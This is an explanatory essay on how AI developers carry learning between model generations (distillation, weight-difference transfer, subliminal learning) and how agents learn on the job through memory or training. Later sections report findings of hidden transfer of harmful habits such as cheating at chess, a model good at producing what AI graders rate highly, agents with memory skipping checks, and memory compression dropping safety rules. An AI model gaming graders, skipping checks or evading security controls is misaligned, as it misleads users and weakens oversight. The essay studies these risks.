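DeepSeek-V4 is the best-documented large example of the method, although DeepSeek used it for something else. The company trained separate specialists for areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, each with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. It then trained one student to match more than ten of these teachers, by minimising

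$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_i w_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$ and $w_i$ is that specialist's weight. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the specialists as starting from the base model and doesn't describe V3.2 as one of the teachers. So this was mainly a way to merge new post-training, and it isn't evidence that DeepSeek copied lessons from its old base.

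DeepSeek could probably have used V3.2 as a teacher too. V4 keeps V3's tokenizer apart from a few added special tokens, so the two models' probabilities are easy to compare. When a developer changes the tokenizer, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, it has to either compare probabilities only for the tokens that both vocabularies share or train the new model on text the old one generated. Forum users have suggested that OpenAI may have partly distilled GPT-5.5 from GPT-5.4, but they have no direct evidence.

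An old teacher can also pass on its mistakes. V3.2's base answers 28.3% of questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall, compared with 55.2% for V4-Pro's base, so training V4-Pro to match V3.2 on factual questions would be a bad idea. Similarly, an old coding assistant that still prefers the renamed function's old name would teach that name to its successor. It therefore makes sense to use the old model as a teacher only on requests where people liked what it did, such as everyday conversation, and newer specialists or direct rewards for the rest.

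### Adding the old update to the new base

The example with two units shows how adding an old update can fail, but it can work when the two bases are close relatives. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, subtracted the weights of an old base from those of the assistant made from it, then added the difference to a newer base:

$$m_{\text{new assistant}} \approx m_{\text{new base}} + \left(m_{\text{old assistant}} - m_{\text{old base}}\right).$$

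They tried this with the 8-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.0 and 3.1. "Instruct" is Meta's name for its post-trained models.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.0 Instruct | Llama 3.1 base | 3.1 base plus 3.0's update | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 81.1 | 56.6 | 79.8 | 86.5 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 28.8 | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 31.5 | 21.9 | 32.6 | 31.3 |
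| General knowledge (MMLU) | 64.9 | 66.8 | 65.1 | 72.9 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 76.6 | 36.4 | 83.3 | 80.5 |

The old post-training update carried over to the new base model, making it a competent assistant with no further training. The resulting model followed instructions slightly better than Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct. But it scored about the same as the old assistant on most tests, and on competition mathematics it gained only a third as much as Meta's new post-training produced.

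The method also worked for customised models. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on Turkish examples and added the resulting change in weights to Llama 3.1 Instruct. This raised the newer model's score on a Turkish knowledge test from 27.7% to 43.2%. The method didn't help with Sinhala, because Llama 3.1 Instruct was already better than the customised older model.

The two Llama bases were good candidates for this because they have the same shape and nearly identical benchmark scores. The result also suggests that their weights are close.

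To test how similar two checkpoints must be for a fine-tuning update to transfer, Lin and colleagues took five public checkpoints from different points in the training of OLMo 2 7B and fine-tuned each on the same 220,000 mathematics examples. The final checkpoint solved 65.5% of the GSM8K problems before fine-tuning and 75.5% after. When added to the final checkpoint without fine-tuning, the update from a checkpoint midway through continued pretraining raised the score to 77.1%, but the update from a checkpoint about a third of the way through the main pretraining lowered it to 19.6%.

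All five versions came from a single run, so they had far more in common than two separately pretrained bases would. Weight-difference transfer therefore looks promising when a developer continues pretraining a base to add newer facts and wants to keep the earlier post-training. It is unlikely to help with a base trained from scratch. Lin and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the method may not work on a trillion-parameter model.

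Even a badly matched update could be a useful starting point for more training. Fine-tuning the version that had fallen to 19.6% raised its score to 78.6%, about 3 points above ordinary fine-tuning. Some of that gain may come from training on the same examples twice, once to make the old update and again on the new base.

### Putting old outputs into the new corpus

In the slow loop, a new base model can learn from an older one by pretraining on text the older model wrote. Web crawls collect some of this text, but a developer can also select it deliberately, for example by including coding sessions that ended with all the tests passing.

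For V4, DeepSeek filtered out batches of automatically generated and templated web pages to reduce the risk of model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output gradually lose variety and accuracy. But it also added agentic data (material about working through tasks with tools) during continued pretraining to improve V4's coding, and models presumably wrote some of that data.

Good transcripts can give a new base model facts and worked solutions, which post-training can then build on. They are much less suitable for transferring the old assistant's manner. If a developer added 100 billion tokens of old transcripts to a corpus the size of V4's, the transcripts would make up about 0.3% of the text. The new base model would learn to imitate the old assistant in suitable contexts, as it would novelists, programmers and forum users, but the developer would still need post-training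 to make the assistant's manner the default.

### Preferences hidden in unrelated data

Old outputs can sometimes pass on traits that don't appear in their content. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the researchers told a teacher model to be obsessed with an animal, then had it continue sequences of numbers. They fine-tuned a student model on the numbers, which never mentioned the animal. The student sometimes picked up the obsession anyway, giving replies such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

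The effect was strong when teacher and student came from the same base, and Cloud and colleagues didn't find it between different ones, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model. Their explanation is that the two start with the same weights. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the base's by a small amount $\Delta$. On any input, its output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ describes how the base's output responds to small changes in each weight. A training step of size $\eta$ that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, we take the product of the two changes:

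$$\Delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

This is never negative, so learning to imitate the teacher on numbers can't move the student away from the teacher overall, and usually moves it closer. Some of that movement may affect what the student says about cats. If the student has a different base model, its $J$ is different and the guarantee no longer holds.

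A skill can also pass between models this way. In *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026), a Qwen model trained to count letters wrote answers to unrelated requests. Training a second copy of the original model on those answers raised its counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. A Nemotron model trained on a Qwen teacher's answers reached 9.5%, about the same as its control's 9.3%, although it could learn to count letters when trained on the task directly.

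In most other experiments with numbers, a new base blocked or greatly weakened the effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), after training on a Qwen teacher's numbers, a Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers and a Llama student in only a few percent. That was still an increase for the Llama student, which named cats in none of 1,000 answers before training.

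But some training methods can still pass a trait to a different base model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used on-policy distillation to teach a fondness for bears. The fondness transferred in 26 of the 30 pairs of different models they tried. In 13 pairs, the student picked up more of it from the other model's teacher than from a teacher made from its own base.

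Transfer through on-policy distillation is easier to explain than transfer through training on numbers, because distillation compares the student's probability for every word, including "bear", with the teacher's. When the researchers removed animal names from the comparison, transfer from a small Pythia model to a larger one almost vanished. Ordinary prose can also transfer preferences to a different model family, according to earlier work that Tang, Anand and Paulo cite.

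If these results apply to commercial models, which are much larger, a developer that trains each refresh on its predecessor's responses could pass on habits that nobody can see in the text, including harmful ones. Dubiński and colleagues also used number sequences to transfer a tendency to cheat at chess between models with the same base. Switching to a new base would help remove such habits, as long as the developer didn't use the old model as an on-policy teacher. It would also remove any good habits passed on in the same way.

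### Replacements that users noticed

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model menu. Many users complained that the new model felt colder and that they had lost a companion or a writing partner. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days and then made GPT-5 warmer.

GPT-5 probably lost the personality that GPT-4o had learned from users because the post-training changed, not because the base did. A change of base isn't established, and the curves of accuracy by date suggest that GPT-5 used the GPT-4o base with continued pretraining. A developer can evidently lose a personality that people like just by changing the post-training. OpenAI could restore the exact personality because it still had the old weights.

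Cassano confirms that Cursor started Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It hasn't been established whether Composer 1.5, the version that Cursor had updated from live use, had a different base. Cassano describes a full new round of training for Composer 2, with continued pretraining on code followed by large-scale reinforcement learning, and doesn't mention copying weight changes from the earlier model.

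Composer 2.5 kept the Kimi K2.5 base. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from deeplearning.ai, Cursor followed the Composer 2 recipe with 25 times as many synthetic tasks. It also began giving the model written hints during reinforcement learning. If the model called a tool incorrectly, Cursor added text suggesting better calls, then used the improved response to teach the model. The tasks and hints should work on another base, and Cursor may soon be able to test this because it is training new models from scratch.

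GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, is the clearest recent case of a more capable model that people found harder to work with. thezvi reports mostly negative reactions and says the model often misjudges what the user wants, a problem that had seemed to be solved. Every, a company whose team of 30 tests new models on its own work, found that Astra wrote worse and stopped too early on coding projects. People with hard mathematical problems were much happier. One user said it finished a project that had taken two months with Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had more to do to make its models "nice to work with" and said upcoming releases would prioritise this.

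OpenAI hasn't confirmed whether GPT-6.2 Astra has a new base. The complaints about Astra aren't enough to tell, since GPT-5 drew similar ones and probably kept its predecessor's base. The problem may come from the graders used in training. thezvi finds Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user meant. If the graders are the cause, OpenAI could replace the base and still get the same problem, because graders can be reused with a new base whether or not they are flawed.

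Altman's plan to improve the model in later releases is realistic if the problem is mainly behavioural, because a refresh can change behaviour quickly. One user who does mathematics with Astra told thezvi that it flatly refused requests at first but became good after a simple update.

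## What learning from deployment do both loops miss?

A refresh can make a model more pleasant for millions of people, but it won't teach the model how one company approves purchases. Imagine an agent that handles purchase requests at an engineering firm. The written policy says only that orders over €5,000 need the finance director's signature. Experienced staff know several other things:

- Finance sends back any equipment request that Priya in operations hasn't seen.
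- It's best to split large orders by department, because each department has its own budget.
- During the year-end spending freeze, the plant manager can approve emergency repairs by phone.
- The cheapest pumps on the market fail after about eight months.

A new employee would learn most of this within a year, but neither loop would normally carry any of it into a later model. The main obstacle is different for each lesson.

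### Why these lessons don't reach the weights

Priya's role is private to the firm, and the main obstacle to training on it is legal. The firm probably uses the agent under business terms that forbid the developer to train on its data. The firm has good reason to want these terms, since a competitor using the same model might otherwise learn how the firm works. Even if the firm gave permission, a few conversations would contain too few wordings of the fact for the model to learn it well.

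Splitting orders is good practice here, but other firms treat it as a way of dodging the approval limit. In this case the obstacle is averaging over users. If 70% of firms want the agent to split large orders, and it does so with probability $a$, the share of orders it handles correctly is

$$0.7a + 0.3(1-a) = 0.3 + 0.4a.$$

This is highest when $a = 1$, so training on everyone's feedback favours always splitting, which is wrong at 30% of firms. More data from the same mix of firms won't help. The developer could instead train the agent to find out which rule applies before it acts, which is useful at every firm.

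The firm makes too few emergency repairs during the freeze for a model to learn from them. It might make two a year, while Cursor collects billions of tokens for each update to Composer. If ten thousand firms each made two, they would produce 20,000 examples a year. A shared model could use these to learn a rare lesson that applies everywhere, such as checking who has authority during a freeze, but it still wouldn't learn that the plant manager has that authority at this firm.

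When the agent orders the pumps, the user is satisfied and the log looks like a success. The failure appears eight months later in maintenance records that the developer never sees, so the developer has no signal to learn from. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks, with users responding every few hours or less often and judging the complete result, but those delays would still be far shorter than eight months. The developer may also have replaced the model by the time the failure appears.

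### Patel's argument about learning on the job

In a 2025 essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel argued that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise. He had spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and he rated the models 5 out of 10 at these tasks. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things about what he and his audience liked, but the models stayed at their starting level however much he adjusted their instructions.

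Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. One student tries to play, makes a mistake and leaves, and the next has to play from written notes about what went wrong. Patel thinks this would never work, however good the notes were.

He also noticed that models do learn within a session. After he had rewritten several paragraphs of an essay, a model's suggestions for the next one improved, but the model lost what it had learned when the session ended. Summaries preserved only some of it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sometimes undid an improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it.

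Patel guessed that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person does. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, replied that his date would be the end of 2028, because AI would speed up the research. In *AI 2027*, developers reach this ability gradually by fine-tuning on job data, first every week and then every day.

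Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed with Patel's view that reinforcement learning is fundamentally unlike human learning, arguing that people also notice when something went well or badly and adjust. He thought models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each attempt, but are improving at both. He also thought fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems.

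OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed with Patel, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. But Nathan Lambert argues in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for the path AI progress is on.

### Writing the lessons down

*When Memories Get Good*, a forum essay, argues for leaving the weights unchanged. At the end of each task, the agent writes a few short notes that stay in its context (the text a model can see when it responds). It also writes longer documentation that it can search later. The approval agent might keep a note to ask Priya about equipment and a file with the history of past requests. The firm can keep all four lessons this way without letting the developer train on anything, although someone would have to tell the agent about the pumps.

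The essay estimates that an agent with a context of 1 million tokens, half of it reserved for the current task, would fill the rest in 50 days if it did ten tasks a day and kept 1,000 tokens of notes on each. By then a new model may be available to inherit the notes and compress them. The essay calls this estimate close to a worst case, since an agent that added only 1,000 tokens a day could continue for 500 days. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* reports that context lengths have been growing thirtyfold each year.

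In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Patel objects that keeping experience in context takes a lot of memory. Llama 3 70B, an older open model, needs 320 kilobytes of working memory for every token in its context. A million-token context would therefore need 320 gigabytes for a single user, more than twice the size of the model's weights. Patel acknowledges that researchers already have several ways to reduce this memory use, and doesn't think architecture is the main obstacle.

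### How well stored memory substitutes for training

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison. It tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 109 tasks in four settings: one code repository, one set of apps, a simulated laboratory and one financial database. The tasks within a setting had a lot in common, as a firm's purchase requests do. The agent made 16 scored attempts at each task before learning anything from it, so its score shows how much earlier tasks had helped.

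The memory method placed records of past attempts in the context, and the training method used reinforcement learning on a small set of weights added to the model.

| Method | Success rate, average of four settings | Success rate, financial database |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 37.0% | 33.1% |
| Best form of memory only | 49.4% | 32.7% |
| Both | 51.6% | 36.3% |

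On average, memory added 20.6 points and training added 8.2. Adding training to the best form of memory gained only another 2.2 points. But each setting had just 21 to 44 tasks, which is very few for reinforcement learning. On the database, which had the most tasks, training did about as well as memory. That could mean training catches up as examples accumulate, though the database may have suited training better.

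In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested written rules instead of full records, using a memory system their company sells. Agents handled each of 97 simulated banking requests four times and could always search about 700 policy documents. After each conversation, the agent learned whether it had succeeded and wrote a rule for next time. In a second version, it also saw the correct solution after a failure.

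| Model | No memory | Rules from verdicts | Rules from corrections | Using the other model's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% | 31.4% |

The last column is encouraging for a firm that wants to change models, because the firm can transfer its agent's lessons to the new model as text. A change to one model's weights usually doesn't work in another.

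These conditions were favorable, though, because the feedback was always correct and the agents met the same requests again. The rules also seemed to help little with other requests. Late in the first round, the memory already held rules from most of the earlier requests, yet the agents succeeded on first attempts about as often as they did without memory. Similarly, an approval agent might master laptop orders without getting any better at pump orders.

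Larger models also leave a lot unlearned. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested frontier models on six kinds of work, including forecasting sales and answering questions about an unfamiliar database. They compared each system's average reward with memory, $r_{\text{mem}}$, to its reward without, $r_0$, and divided the difference by the largest improvement possible:

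$$g = \frac{r_{\text{mem}} - r_0}{r_{\max} - r_0}.$$

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context scored highest, at 25.4%. Dedicated memory systems generally did worse than this simple approach. The most expensive one, at $62.80 a run, scored 8.6%.

Agents also failed to correct early mistakes and outdated beliefs. After Priya leaves the firm, an agent with the old note may keep sending requests to her abandoned inbox.

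An undocumented process is harder still, because the agent first has to discover the rules. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026) tests an agent that decides whether purchases comply with a company's rules, but the researchers supplied the company's knowledge as documents. At the engineering firm, the agent would have to work out Priya's role from unexplained rejections, or ask someone.

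### Training a model for one organisation

Some skills may be hard to write down, as Patel's saxophone example suggests. A developer could instead train a separate version of the model for the firm. Jackson and colleagues say Cursor is exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations or types of work. The start-up Engram wants its models to keep training so that they learn the particular context of a job, according to an interview in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*.

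A separate version of the model for one firm would avoid averaging over other firms, and that firm could agree to the use of its data. But the developer would have only that firm's examples to train it on. Patel points out that online learning has so far worked in products by teaching a model the same thing from a very large number of users, as with Cursor's Tab model.

He suggests on-policy self-distillation as one way to get more from scarce data. The teacher is the model after a week on the job, and the student is the same model without that week's context, so the training doesn't require anyone to judge the outcome.

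*Route to Remember* (2026) used self-distillation to store a user's history in a model's weights. The model recalled recent material well but forgot facts as they aged, and couldn't detect when a fact had never been recorded. A searchable text store did better on both. The paper recommends letting the trained model answer, then checking the answer against the text. This check would be essential for approvals, because a model that invents a rule could authorise a payment nobody agreed to.

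*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) also found problems with revising instructions. One method that rewrote a model's prompt raised accuracy on financial questions by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that improvement when it moved on to biology. Of the eight methods tested, only a form of self-distillation ended at or above its starting score in all three subjects. Changing the weights may therefore be worthwhile for an agent whose work varies a lot, although *When Memories Get Good* notes that a firm with its own weights may have to retrain whenever a new model comes out.

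Notes and separate weights don't solve the problem with the pumps, because someone still has to connect the failures to an order from eight months earlier. Even then, the firm can't repeat those months with a different supplier to find out whether the pumps were to blame, whereas a coding model can try to fix the same bug a thousand times.

### Are models that can't learn on the job less dangerous?

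This gap is partly reassuring, because a model that a bank has used for a year still has the same weights as on its first day. It hasn't learned from private experience that nobody tested. Stephanie Chan points out in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) that many evaluation and alignment techniques assume a single, static base model. Those techniques are easier to rely on while that assumption holds.

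A lack of local knowledge also limits what a model can do. A newly installed model doesn't know about Priya or the plant manager's phone approvals, which would be useful to someone trying to get a fraudulent payment through the engineering firm. In his 2025 essay, Patel describes the opposite extreme, in which copies of a model learn every job in the economy and pool what they learn. He thinks such a model could quickly become superintelligent in practice, even without better algorithms. Models that can't absorb private knowledge are further from that scenario.

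Both loops can still pass on dangerous skills that are useful everywhere. If developers train on many users' attempts to get past broken permissions, a later model may become very good at getting around security controls. Every copy then has this ability from the day of release, even where nobody taught it the skill. Testing before release helps guard against this, but it can miss problems nobody thought to test for, as it did with GPT-4o's sycophancy.

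Stored memory can also change an agent's behaviour after testing ends. In the database experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues, agents with memory increasingly submitted answers without running a query first. On the last task of one run, the agent with memory skipped the query in all 16 attempts, while the agent without memory ran one every time. Both agents had the same weights, so the agent with memory would have looked careful in a test on the first day. Adding reinforcement learning restored much of the checking. An approval agent could similarly stop checking signatures after months of routine requests.

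An agent's memory can also lose safety rules. Tablan and colleagues cite earlier work in which compression lost 60% of the facts in an agent's context and silently dropped constraints on its behaviour. A rule that the agent must never approve its own requests could disappear this way.

Developers can't test an agent with every possible memory. Twenty notes, each present or absent, allow about a million combinations, and a firm's real notes are usually private. The firm could test the agent with its own notes and repeat the tests as the notes change. It can also read and delete a note, which is much easier than removing one lesson from a model's weights. But if several agents share a memory, one bad rule in it can affect them all and remain there after the model is replaced.

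The claim that these models are less dangerous is therefore more convincing for a model without memory than for an agent that keeps notes. The longer an agent has been deployed at a firm, the less anyone can infer about its behaviour from tests of the weights alone.
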